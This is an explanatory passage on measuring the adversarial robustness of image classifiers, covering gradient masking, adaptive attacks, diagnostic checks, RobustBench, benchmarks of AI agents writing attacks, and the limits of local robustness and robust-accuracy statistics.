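| FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 s | 1.39 GB |
| Free adversarial training | 44.3% | 1,979 s | 1.40 GB |
| NuAT (one step) | 50.1% | 2,937 s | 1.90 GB |
| GradAlign (one step) | 48.0% | 5,612 s | 2.01 GB |
| PGD | 44.3% | 6,954 s | 1.30 GB |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB |

PGD training took three and a half times as long as FGSM training. This is less than the ratio of their passes for ten steps, probably because both methods also spend time loading data and updating weights. PGD's peak memory was no higher, as expected for an attack that repeats the same step.

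Free adversarial training saves time by using each batch several times and reusing the gradients. It matched plain PGD's robust accuracy in 28% of the time. NuAT uses one attack step and adds a penalty when the network's outputs change too much near a training image. Its robust accuracy of 50.1% is probably best compared with the 50.5% for PGD with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights, rather than with plain PGD's 44.3%. NuAT therefore comes within half a point of PGD in 42% of the time. Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD both with and without it.

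Using a one-step attack doesn't guarantee fast training. GradAlign uses one, but its training takes 81% as long as PGD training because it also computes a penalty on differences between the gradients at neighbouring points. The penalty is meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses almost all its robustness while its clean accuracy stays high.

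For small networks, testing can take more computation than training. FGSM training with 49,000 images, 100 rounds and 4 passes per image takes about 20 million passes. Running AutoAttack on the finished model's 10,000 test images takes about 37 million, based on the averages that Scionis and colleagues measured. Ten-step PGD training would take about 108 million passes, and testing the resulting model would take about 44 million.

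## Does a failed attack mean the classifier is robust?

When an attack finds nothing, either there is no adversarial example within the budget or the search missed one. A proof can sometimes show that none exists. For most large classifiers, the only evidence of robustness is a list of failed attacks, and its value depends on why they failed. Many published defences made the gradients useless for finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves, which researchers call gradient masking.

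### Too few steps and saturated losses

The simplest mistake is to stop the attack too early. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-tested a defence that combines several networks in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). The original attack, PGD with ten steps, left robust accuracy at 48%, but 100 steps reduced it to zero. Steps that are too small have the same effect as too few steps, while steps that are too large make the search jump over adversarial examples.

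More steps don't help if the loss is saturated, as cross-entropy is when the logits are very large. Take the three-pixel classifier from the PGD example, whose margin at (0.50, 0.40, 0.97) is m = 0.13, and multiply both logits by 1,000. Every image keeps its label, so (0.60, 0.40, 1.00) is still an adversarial example. The margin at the original image is now 130, and the cross-entropy gradient is

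−p · 1,000∇m, where p = 1/(1 + e¹³⁰) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁵⁷

is the probability of the wrong class. The smallest positive number that a 32-bit format can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores p as zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, and PGD never leaves the original image, however many steps it takes and however large ε is.

Changing the loss fixes the attack. The logit margin has a gradient of 1,000 × (2, 1, 1) here, and the same two steps as before reach the adversarial example. This change also works against defensive distillation. When Pintor and colleagues re-tested that defense, the original attack left its accuracy at 95%, and an attack on the logits reduced it to 1%.

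No single loss works against every defence, though. DLR is immune to this kind of saturation, but on a defence that rejects suspicious images, attacks using it left accuracy at 68%, while attacks using cross-entropy reduced it to 3%.

### Layers without a usable gradient

Some defences alter the image before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG file or rounding its pixel values. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero and no gradient passes through it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call such missing or incorrect gradients shattered, and introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around them. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome layer with a similar function that has a usable slope. If the layer g changes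 the image only slightly, the replacement can be the identity function, which gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Suppose the three-pixel classifier, with its original logits, first rounds each pixel to one decimal place. With ε = 0.10 and steps of 0.06 as before, PGD with BPDA goes as follows:

| Step | Image | After rounding | Margin m | Signs of the approximate loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
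| Start | (0.50, 0.40, 0.97) | (0.5, 0.4, 1.0) | 0.10 | (+, +, +) |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.46, 1.00) | (0.6, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.10 | (+, −, +) |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.40, 1.00) | (0.6, 0.4, 1.0) | −0.10 | label is wrong |

The true gradient is zero at the starting image, so ordinary PGD would not have moved. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues also found that the replacement has to be used only in the backward pass. Using it in the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker on one defence and useless on another.

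A common shortcut is to attack the network without its protective layer and hope that the result transfers to the defended classifier. This can make a defence look more robust than it is. Such an attack left a classifier defended by JPEG compression with 74% accuracy, but Pintor and colleagues reduced that to 1% with BPDA and a stronger attack.

### Random defences

Other defences resize, shift or add noise to the image at random each time they classify it. One gradient then describes only one random draw, and the next draw may point elsewhere. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws t₁ to t_n:

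g = (1/n) · [∇ₓL(t₁(x), y) + … + ∇ₓL(t_n(x), y)].

Transfer attacks also average gradients over altered copies of an image, but here the attacker averages over the same kind of randomness the defence uses. Suppose one component of the true average gradient is 1, and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. One draw gives the right sign about 58% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and gives the right sign about 98% of the time, but takes 100 times the computation.

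Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence that applied random transformations to its input. They reduced its accuracy under attack from 32% to zero by averaging gradients over the transformations, taking more steps and correcting the attack program.

### Very deep and iterative defences

A defence may also run a long loop before it classifies, such as an optimisation that moves the image towards the nearest "natural" one. Backpropagation through hundreds of repetitions multiplies many slopes together, so the gradient can shrink towards zero or become extremely large. Athalye and colleagues avoid backpropagating through the loop by reparameterisation. They write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop g leaves unchanged, i.e. g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z and can leave the loop out of the gradient calculation.

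Diffusion purification is a newer defence of this type. It adds noise to the image, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, reports that the defence's measured robustness collapsed when researchers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this. The survey also cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates, so masking can occur even in a network with no unusual components.

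### Broken defences, 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. None of the nine claims of white-box robustness came with a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues' attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partly, reducing accuracy to 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the attacks did not invalidate their claims.

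After that, developers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of papers using such attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show how often defences fail in general.

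The attacks needed no new techniques. The original evaluations often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They also often used a loss that did not track the attack's success, so even a perfect optimiser could have maximised it without changing the label. Tramèr and colleagues usually did better with a simpler attack, which used plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss and targeted the one or two components of the defence that mattered.

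An adaptive attack can also be weak because its settings are poorly chosen. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defence scores how suspicious each input looks. The adapted attack raises the cross-entropy while keeping the suspicion score low, and a weight β balances the two goals. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 39.6% at β = 0, 27.2% at β = 0.1 and 34.7% at β = 1. Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 also raised the undefended model's accuracy from 0.3% to 2.6%, so the larger weight had weakened the attack. The defence's robust accuracy is therefore at most 27.2%, and an untested value of β might lower it further.

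### Diagnostic checks

Some results cannot occur if the attack works properly, so getting one means the search is faulty, even when nobody knows where the adversarial examples are. Most of the checks below come from Athalye and colleagues.

| Check | What a sound attack gives | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Use more steps | Accuracy falls or levels off | The search overshoots, or returns its last point instead of its best |
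| Compare one step with many | Many steps do better | The search is stuck at a local maximum |
| Raise ε | Accuracy keeps falling | The gradients don't lead to adversarial examples |
| Remove the limit on ε | Accuracy reaches 0% | The loss is saturated or the gradient is useless |
| Try transfer and gradient-free attacks | They do no better than the white-box attack | The model masks its gradients |
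| Sample 100,000 or more random points within ε | They fool the model only on images where the gradient attack also succeeds | The gradient attack missed easy examples |

The cross-entropy attack on a ballot classifier failed the check with unlimited ε, although it could have replaced the image with any other. The same attack fails this check on the three-pixel classifier when the logits are multiplied by 1,000.

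Published evaluations still fail these checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that Sabre, a defence published that year, was more accurate under 100 steps of PGD than under single-step FGSM. Sabre's evaluation also reported 30% accuracy for adversarial training at ε = 0.3, when the correct figure was above 90%. Comparing a baseline with earlier measurements is therefore also a useful check. Correcting one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence.

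Passing every check is weaker evidence than failing one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs from 2018 as a sufficient test, although the signs miss some cases of masking. Carlini and colleagues describe the longer checklist in their 2019 guide as neither necessary nor sufficient, because a worthless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences had not done so.

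### Indicators of attack failure

The checks above compare the results of whole attacks. Pintor and colleagues instead look inside a single run and define six indicators that a program can compute for each image:

| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | BPDA, or a loss on the logits |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
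| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself | Attack the whole defence |
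| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with unlimited ε | A different loss |

The first two run on a small sample of images before the main attack, because a full attack would be pointless if either detected a problem. Silent success was widespread, and the PGD code in four popular attack libraries allowed it.

For each of seven defences known to have flawed evaluations, at least one indicator flagged the original attack. Under those attacks, defensive distillation kept 95% accuracy and the other defences kept between 32% and 85%. Under the repaired attacks, none kept more than 9%. No indicator flagged the attacks on an ordinary network or on an adversarially trained one with 48% robust accuracy.

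The sixth indicator also fired on six well-regarded robust models, five of them from RobustBench. On each, Auto-PGD failed on at least two of ten images even with unlimited ε, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that the evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong for the five RobustBench models, at least as a judgement on their reported robust accuracy. Xie and colleagues later combined 17 attacks, which barely lowered the robust accuracy AutoAttack had measured on most of the robust models they tested. A search can evidently fail when ε is unlimited and still work well within 8/255.

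### RobustBench's rules and its "best known" column

RobustBench runs AutoAttack in the same form on every model, so it can't adapt the attack to each defence. It restricts the defences instead. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, accept only models that

- have, in general, non-zero gradients with respect to the input;
- give the same output every time for the same image;
- contain no optimisation loop.

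These rules respectively exclude the most obvious cases of the shattered, random and vanishing gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. The stated reason is that defences that break the rules, except those with provable guarantees, often hinder gradient attacks without making the model much more robust.

According to Pintor and colleagues, the leaderboard also flags an evaluation as possibly unreliable when Square Attack yields a lower robust accuracy than the three gradient-based attacks. This automates one of the diagnostic checks, but a query-based search can easily miss the same adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. A separate "best known" column therefore lists the lowest robust accuracy from any accepted evaluation, and Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

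The CIFAR-100 entry for MeanSparse shows why the column matters. *MeanSparse* (2024) inserts an operator before each activation function in an adversarially trained model. The operator replaces values close to a feature's average with the average itself. If a feature averages 0.40 and the range extends 0.10 either way, an input of 0.45 becomes 0.40. The output is constant within that range, so no gradient passes through. Features outside the range still have a gradient, and the model meets the entry rules.

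AutoAttack measured the MeanSparse model's robust accuracy at 44.78%, and the flag for an unreliable evaluation did not appear. Auto-PGD with BPDA, which lets the gradient through the range that the MeanSparse operator blocks, reduced the figure to 42.25%. As of April 2026, this put MeanSparse second on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, behind the model it was built on, whose best known figure is 42.66%. The operator had seemed to add about two percentage points of robust accuracy, but no sign of that gain remained under the adapted attack.

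On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the top entry has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A version of MeanSparse is again second, with a robust accuracy of 73.10%. An ordinary network on the same list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a defence that seemed to match the best of these models without adversarial training. The paper reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, well above the records at the time.

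The defence makes four copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and feeds all the copies to one network. It takes a separate prediction from each of several layers, because an attack that changes the last layer's prediction often doesn't change those of earlier layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that one badly wrong layer can't determine the result. It shifts each layer's logits so that the highest is zero, does the same for each class across the layers, and then uses, for example, the third-highest value for each class.

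Attacks on the model also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a good sign, on the hypothesis that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful will also be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the model with the published code and found severe gradient masking. A plot of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the randomness. They also ran a unit test, which retrains the last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

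They then built a stronger attack in stages. These are the robust accuracies on 100 test images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with further tuning and a loss on the logits | 11.3% | 13.8% |
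| Best of this and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the search. The same shortcut failed against JPEG compression, but here the simplified copy was close enough to the real defence for the attack to transfer.

The first version of the re-evaluation ran several attacks in a row and mistakenly measured each one's perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found perturbations as large as 160/255, twenty times the limit, and argued that the defence kept non-trivial robustness when attacks stayed within the limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the table gives their corrected results. They now save the altered images to disk and use a second program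 to check them against the original images and the original defence.

The corrected figures show that the defence has some robustness, but far less than the original evaluation suggested. The test doesn't cover the versions with adversarial training, because their developers had not released them. Recognisable perturbations are poor evidence of robustness, since this model produced them and still failed on most images.

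### Can AI agents write adapted attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models that can run code do this work. The model gets a defence's source code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that perturbs the images within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises.

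The agents worked through four tasks in order. The best one on real code in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51 real defences:

| Task | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find a useful direction with one FGSM step | 13 |
| Break it with PGD | 11 |

The agent failed at the first task on twenty defences, mostly because it could not convert their image-processing code into a suitable form. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. Masked gradients caused most of the later failures. When a gradient existed but did not help the attack, the agent never correctly identified a fix. This diagnosis is the part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought could not be automated.

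The results improved quickly. In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. Taking the best result from several agents raised these scores to 37% and 87%. These are the newest published scores on the benchmark, but the models are now well out of date, so current agents can probably do better. A perfect score may be impossible because the collection includes some adversarially trained models, and the best of these keep more than half their clean accuracy under every known attack.

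In later work, agents improve the attacks themselves. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to tune and blend three existing image attacks, but not to write new ones for a given defence. *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to write new attack algorithms against classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples, and these beat attacks designed by hand. *Claudini* (2026) reports a similar result for attacks on language models, and proposes that every new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated search. In the 2025 benchmark, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so developers could afford to run one before publication.

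## Why do attack results describe only the neighbourhoods that were searched?

An attack on an image tests local robustness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call a classifier f locally robust at an image x with true label y if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε, the class with the highest logit in f(x′) is y.

For images, the pixels of x′ must also stay between 0 and 1. The permitted x′ form the neighbourhood of x, also called the ball of radius ε around x. The maximal safe radius is the largest radius at which the label stays the same throughout the ball. Minimum-norm attacks give an upper bound on it.

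The definition requires the classifier to output the label y throughout the ball, even where y is no longer the right answer. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) contrasts this "constant-in-the-ball" notion with an "exact-in-the-ball" one, where the classifier has to match the true label at every point. The two give different results when a perturbation changes what the picture shows. For example, if an attacker redraws a 3 as a 7, a classifier that still outputs "3" passes the constant version but fails the exact one. Attack results use the constant version because nobody has labelled all the perturbed images.

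### What a success and a failure prove

Local robustness is a statement about every point in the ball, so one counterexample refutes it. When an attack finds a wrongly labelled x′ within the budget, anyone can confirm the failure by running the classifier on x′. An attack that finds no such point has checked only some of the ball, and the classifier may still mislabel a point elsewhere in it.

This makes measured robust accuracy an upper bound. For each test image i, let rᵢ be 1 if the classifier is locally robust there and 0 otherwise. Let aᵢ be 1 if the classifier labels the original correctly and the attack finds nothing. Whenever rᵢ is 1 there is nothing to find, so aᵢ is 1 too. Therefore aᵢ ≥ rᵢ for every image, and

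measured robust accuracy = average of aᵢ ≥ average of rᵢ = true robust accuracy.

If a classifier still labels 570 of 1,000 images correctly after an attack, it is locally robust on at most 570 of the 1,000. The attack alone doesn't prove that it is robust on any of them. Scionis and colleagues make the related point that AutoAttack can't show whether a high score comes from a strong defence or a weak search.

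Upper bounds on robust accuracy cannot show which of two classifiers is more robust. If the bounds are 60% for classifier A and 57% for classifier B, the true figures could be 50% and 56%. For example, MeanSparse lost its apparent two-point gain on CIFAR-100 when researchers adapted the attack to MeanSparse.

The argument also holds only if every counted success is valid. In the first re-evaluation of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, some perturbations were twenty times the limit. This mistake can make the measured robust accuracy lower than the true one.

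### One image and one ball

Each run of an attack searches a single ball around one image, and these balls are tiny compared with the space of possible images. With ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, each component can vary over at most 16/255 of its range. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ball therefore fills at most (16/255)^3072, or about 10^−3694, of the whole space. The balls around all 10,000 test images together fill at most about 10^−3690.

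Those figures exaggerate the problem, since nearly all of that space is noise that no camera would produce. But new photographs also fall outside the tested neighbourhoods. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that even proving a classifier robust in every neighbourhood of one set does not imply that it is robust in others.

Within a ball, the gradient describes the classifier only near the point where the attacker computes it. FGSM failed on the three-pixel classifier because the unit h was inactive at the original image, so the gradient there did not show that h would switch on during the step.

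Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that every classifier with at least two labels fails to be locally robust somewhere, however small the radius ε is. On a straight line between an input with label a and an input with label b, the label must change at some point, and every ball around that point contains inputs with different labels.

Their example is a classifier that takes a single number and switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. The training inputs are 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The closest to the switch is 0.7, which is 0.0054 away, so the classifier passes a robustness test with ε = 0.005 at all five inputs. At the switch itself, it is not robust for any ε.

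Izza and Marques-Silva's theorem means that we can't infer that a network is robust everywhere from its robustness at every point we tested. But they go too far in concluding that efforts to certify robustness are futile and that verification competitions are wrong whenever they report a network to be robust. A proof that the label holds within 0.005 of the input 0.7 is still correct even if the label changes at 0.6946, which is outside that range. A classifier also has to change its answer somewhere between a dog and a truck, and it does little harm if that happens at a blend of the two that nobody will photograph.

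### Searching away from the test images

*Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness* (Hu, Shah and colleagues, 2019) looks for failures outside the usual neighbourhoods. Its attack searches for a pair of images within ε of each other that the classifier labels differently. It starts from two nearly identical images, moves one with PGD while the other stays fixed, then swaps their roles. After many rounds, the pair can be far from where it began. The attack needs no true label because it only checks whether the classifier's labels for the two images differ.

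They tested networks that they had adversarially trained with 30 steps of PGD, using small ℓ∞ budgets (0.1 for MNIST and 0.005, or about 1.3/255, for CIFAR-10).

| Adversarially trained network | PGD around test images | Search with moving pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.9% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.2% | 98.3% |

Such pairs exist for any classifier that uses more than one label, by a theorem of Izza and Marques-Silva, so the gap is less dramatic than it looks. The rates also count the pairs from 100 successive rounds on each of 100 starting pairs, so the 10,000 results are not independent. It is more worrying that some of the final pairs look like clear digits. One search started from random noise and ended with two nearly identical images that a person might read as an 8, but the network labelled them differently. Hu and colleagues do not report how many pairs were recognisable.

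A classifier's label can also be stable around an image and still differ from the one people would choose. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the classifiers gave different labels with high confidence, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On pictures made with a given classifier, its label matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice about 86% of the time.

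The scores are near chance partly because of the design. The two classifiers behind each picture give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person, and the average over the four has to be about 50%. The scores show mainly that none of the four was much closer to human judgement than the others. Another 17 robust models provide a better test because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make the pictures. Those models agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure agreement on ordinary photographs. They do show that a classifier's stability around test images does not determine where its boundaries lie elsewhere.

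### From separate images to a percentage

Robust accuracy averages the results for many separate balls. If the test images are a random sample from some larger collection, statistics can say how far the average is likely to be from the figure for the whole collection. For a measured proportion p on n images, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 57%, this gives ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and ±1.0 for 10,000. Samples of 1,000 are common. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images for every model, and two of their CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies of 51.1% and 51.0% under AutoAttack, a difference of one image.

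Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because images on which the attack succeeds against both models, or fails against both, don't affect the difference. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, the attack succeeds only against model B on 40 and only against model A on 20. Model A's accuracy under attack is then 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about ±1.5. If each model were tested on a separate random sample, the interval for the difference would be about ±4.3, too wide to show that model A is better.

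The confidence interval estimates accuracy under the same attack on more images, but accuracy under a stronger attack could be much lower. One CIFAR-10 defence described earlier had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. On 10,000 images, the interval around that figure would run from 88.9% to 90.1%, yet accuracy was 0.49% under the same attack with a different loss.

Only the upper end of the interval therefore limits true robust accuracy. If an attack leaves 57% accuracy on 1,000 random images, true robust accuracy on the whole collection is probably no higher than about 60%. It could be below the lower end, about 54%, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed.

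The interval also holds only if future images come from the same collection and go through the same processing. Even on ImageNet, results vary more than sampling error alone would suggest. Reznik and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 62.3% for an adversarially trained Swin-L model under AutoAttack, on 1,000 random validation images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Xie and colleagues measured 57.26% for the same model with the same attack and budget, which is outside the first figure's interval of ±3.0 points. The gap could come from an unusually easy sample or from a difference in how the two groups resized and cropped the images.

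### A million pictures from the web

To test a different kind of image, Xie and colleagues built a collection called CC1M from Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million captioned web images. They removed placeholders for unavailable images, then pictures with no meaningful content, such as stray icons. To remove outliers, they scored each remaining image by its local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how densely other images surround it in the internal representation of the image–text model CLIP. They kept the million images with scores closest to the median.

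The web images have captions but no ImageNet labels, so ordinary robust accuracy is undefined for them. Xie and colleagues replaced the true label with the model's own prediction on the unaltered image:

relative robustness = share of images whose predicted label the attack fails to change.

Relative robustness is a weaker requirement than ordinary robustness because it also counts answers that are wrong but stable. So on any one set of labelled images, it can't be lower than robust accuracy.

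Under the 100-step Probability Margin Attack, the five highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench had relative robustness above 59% on the ImageNet test set and below 19% on CC1M. The order of the models also changed between the two datasets.

A weak attack can't explain such low scores, since attacks can only overestimate robustness. The number of images can't explain the drop either, although Xie and colleagues describe it as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. The same five models scored between 16.3% and 17.6% under AutoAttack on a random 10,000 images from CC1M. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise but does not lower it by 40 points. The cause must be the kind of images, the measure, or both.

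The measure of success probably matters a lot. Many web pictures show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or show several things at once. A model that must output one class may give its top two almost equal logits, and a tiny perturbation can then swap one poor answer for another. That counts as a successful attack, though it may do no harm. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the web pictures and ImageNet, and also tested CLIP, which compares images with text instead of assigning them to a fixed list of classes.

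A fairer comparison would use only web images that clearly show one ImageNet class, labelled by people. Until someone does that, CC1M is good evidence that a test-set score doesn't carry over to arbitrary pictures, but weaker evidence that these models would make dangerous mistakes on the photographs they were built for.

The change in ranking should also be interpreted cautiously, because the five models are close to tied on the subset of 10,000 images. Their AutoAttack scores there differ by only 1.3 points, and each has a sampling error of about ±0.7. On the ImageNet test set, AutoAttack separated the same five models by 4 points.

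### Changing the budget

A result at one ε is weak evidence about larger budgets. An image that withstands attack at 8/255 may be misclassified at 9/255 or withstand attack up to 30/255. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues measured how much the choice of ε affects rankings by running AutoAttack on 30 defences at ten budgets each. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

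Some of this movement in the ranking is noise. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a difference of 16 images in 1,000 can move a model by four places. Very small and very large budgets also add to the movement, because the ranking follows clean accuracy near ε = 0 and depends on the few images still classified correctly at large budgets.

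Other reversals are too large to be noise. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ attacks has a robust accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 58.9% for one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At larger budgets the second model has the higher robust accuracy, so testing only at the standard budget would miss the reversal.

Scionis and colleagues propose a score that uses the whole curve, the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, take the smallest label-changing perturbation found on each model, and call its size the distance. Then

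DOI = (a model's average distance) / (average, over images, of the largest distance on any model).

By this score, the two models are nearly equal under ℓ2, at 59.5% and 60.4%. The DOI does not depend on one chosen ε, but it weights every part of the curve equally, including budgets that perhaps no attacker needs or that may change what the picture shows. It also changes when a new model is added to the comparison.

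### Changing the norm

Robustness under one norm implies some robustness under another. The ℓ∞ size of a perturbation is never larger than its ℓ2 size, so a classifier that is locally robust within 8/255 under ℓ∞ is also robust within 8/255 (about 0.031) under ℓ2. But the standard ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 16 times as large. In the other direction, the ℓ2 size of a perturbation is at most √d times its ℓ∞ size, where d is the number of input values (3072 for CIFAR-10). Robustness within 0.5 under ℓ2 therefore guarantees robustness under ℓ∞ only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255.

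Beyond these small guarantees, the results depend on the model. The table shows how five of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences rank by DOI under each norm.

| Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |
| ℓ1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| ℓ2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| ℓ∞ | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2nd | 3rd | 7th | 15th |

The best model under ℓ∞ has a robust accuracy of 66.5% at 8/255 but only 9.1% under ℓ1 at the standard budget of 12. The ranked models also differ in size and training data, so the training norm may not be the only cause. Two ResNet-18 networks by the same researchers allow a cleaner comparison. The one trained under ℓ2 ranks 2nd under ℓ1 and 12th under ℓ∞, while the one trained under ℓ∞ ranks 16th under ℓ1 and 9th under ℓ∞.

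The pattern is weaker on ImageNet. Three related models, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks, rank in the top four of ten under every norm. A model that is highly robust under one norm can therefore be highly robust under others, but an evaluator has to test whether it is.

### Rotations, brightness and patches

Many ordinary changes to a photograph move it outside every ball searched in a standard test. Adding 0.1 to every component makes a picture only slightly brighter but moves it 25.5/255 under ℓ∞, over three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Rotating a picture by a few degrees can change pixels along an edge from black to white, an ℓ∞ distance of 1. An attack result at 8/255 therefore doesn't show how the classifier would handle either changed image.

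Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define neighbourhoods that suit such changes. They describe a perturbation by a function with a few settings, such as a brightness level or a number of pixels to shift. The neighbourhood of x is every image that the permitted settings produce, and it replaces the ball in the definition of local robustness. Some of these neighbourhoods are small enough to search completely. For example, allowing shifts of up to three whole pixels in each direction gives 7 × 7 = 49 images, counting the original. Checking them all and finding no wrong label proves local robustness to those shifts, which a gradient attack on a norm ball can never do.

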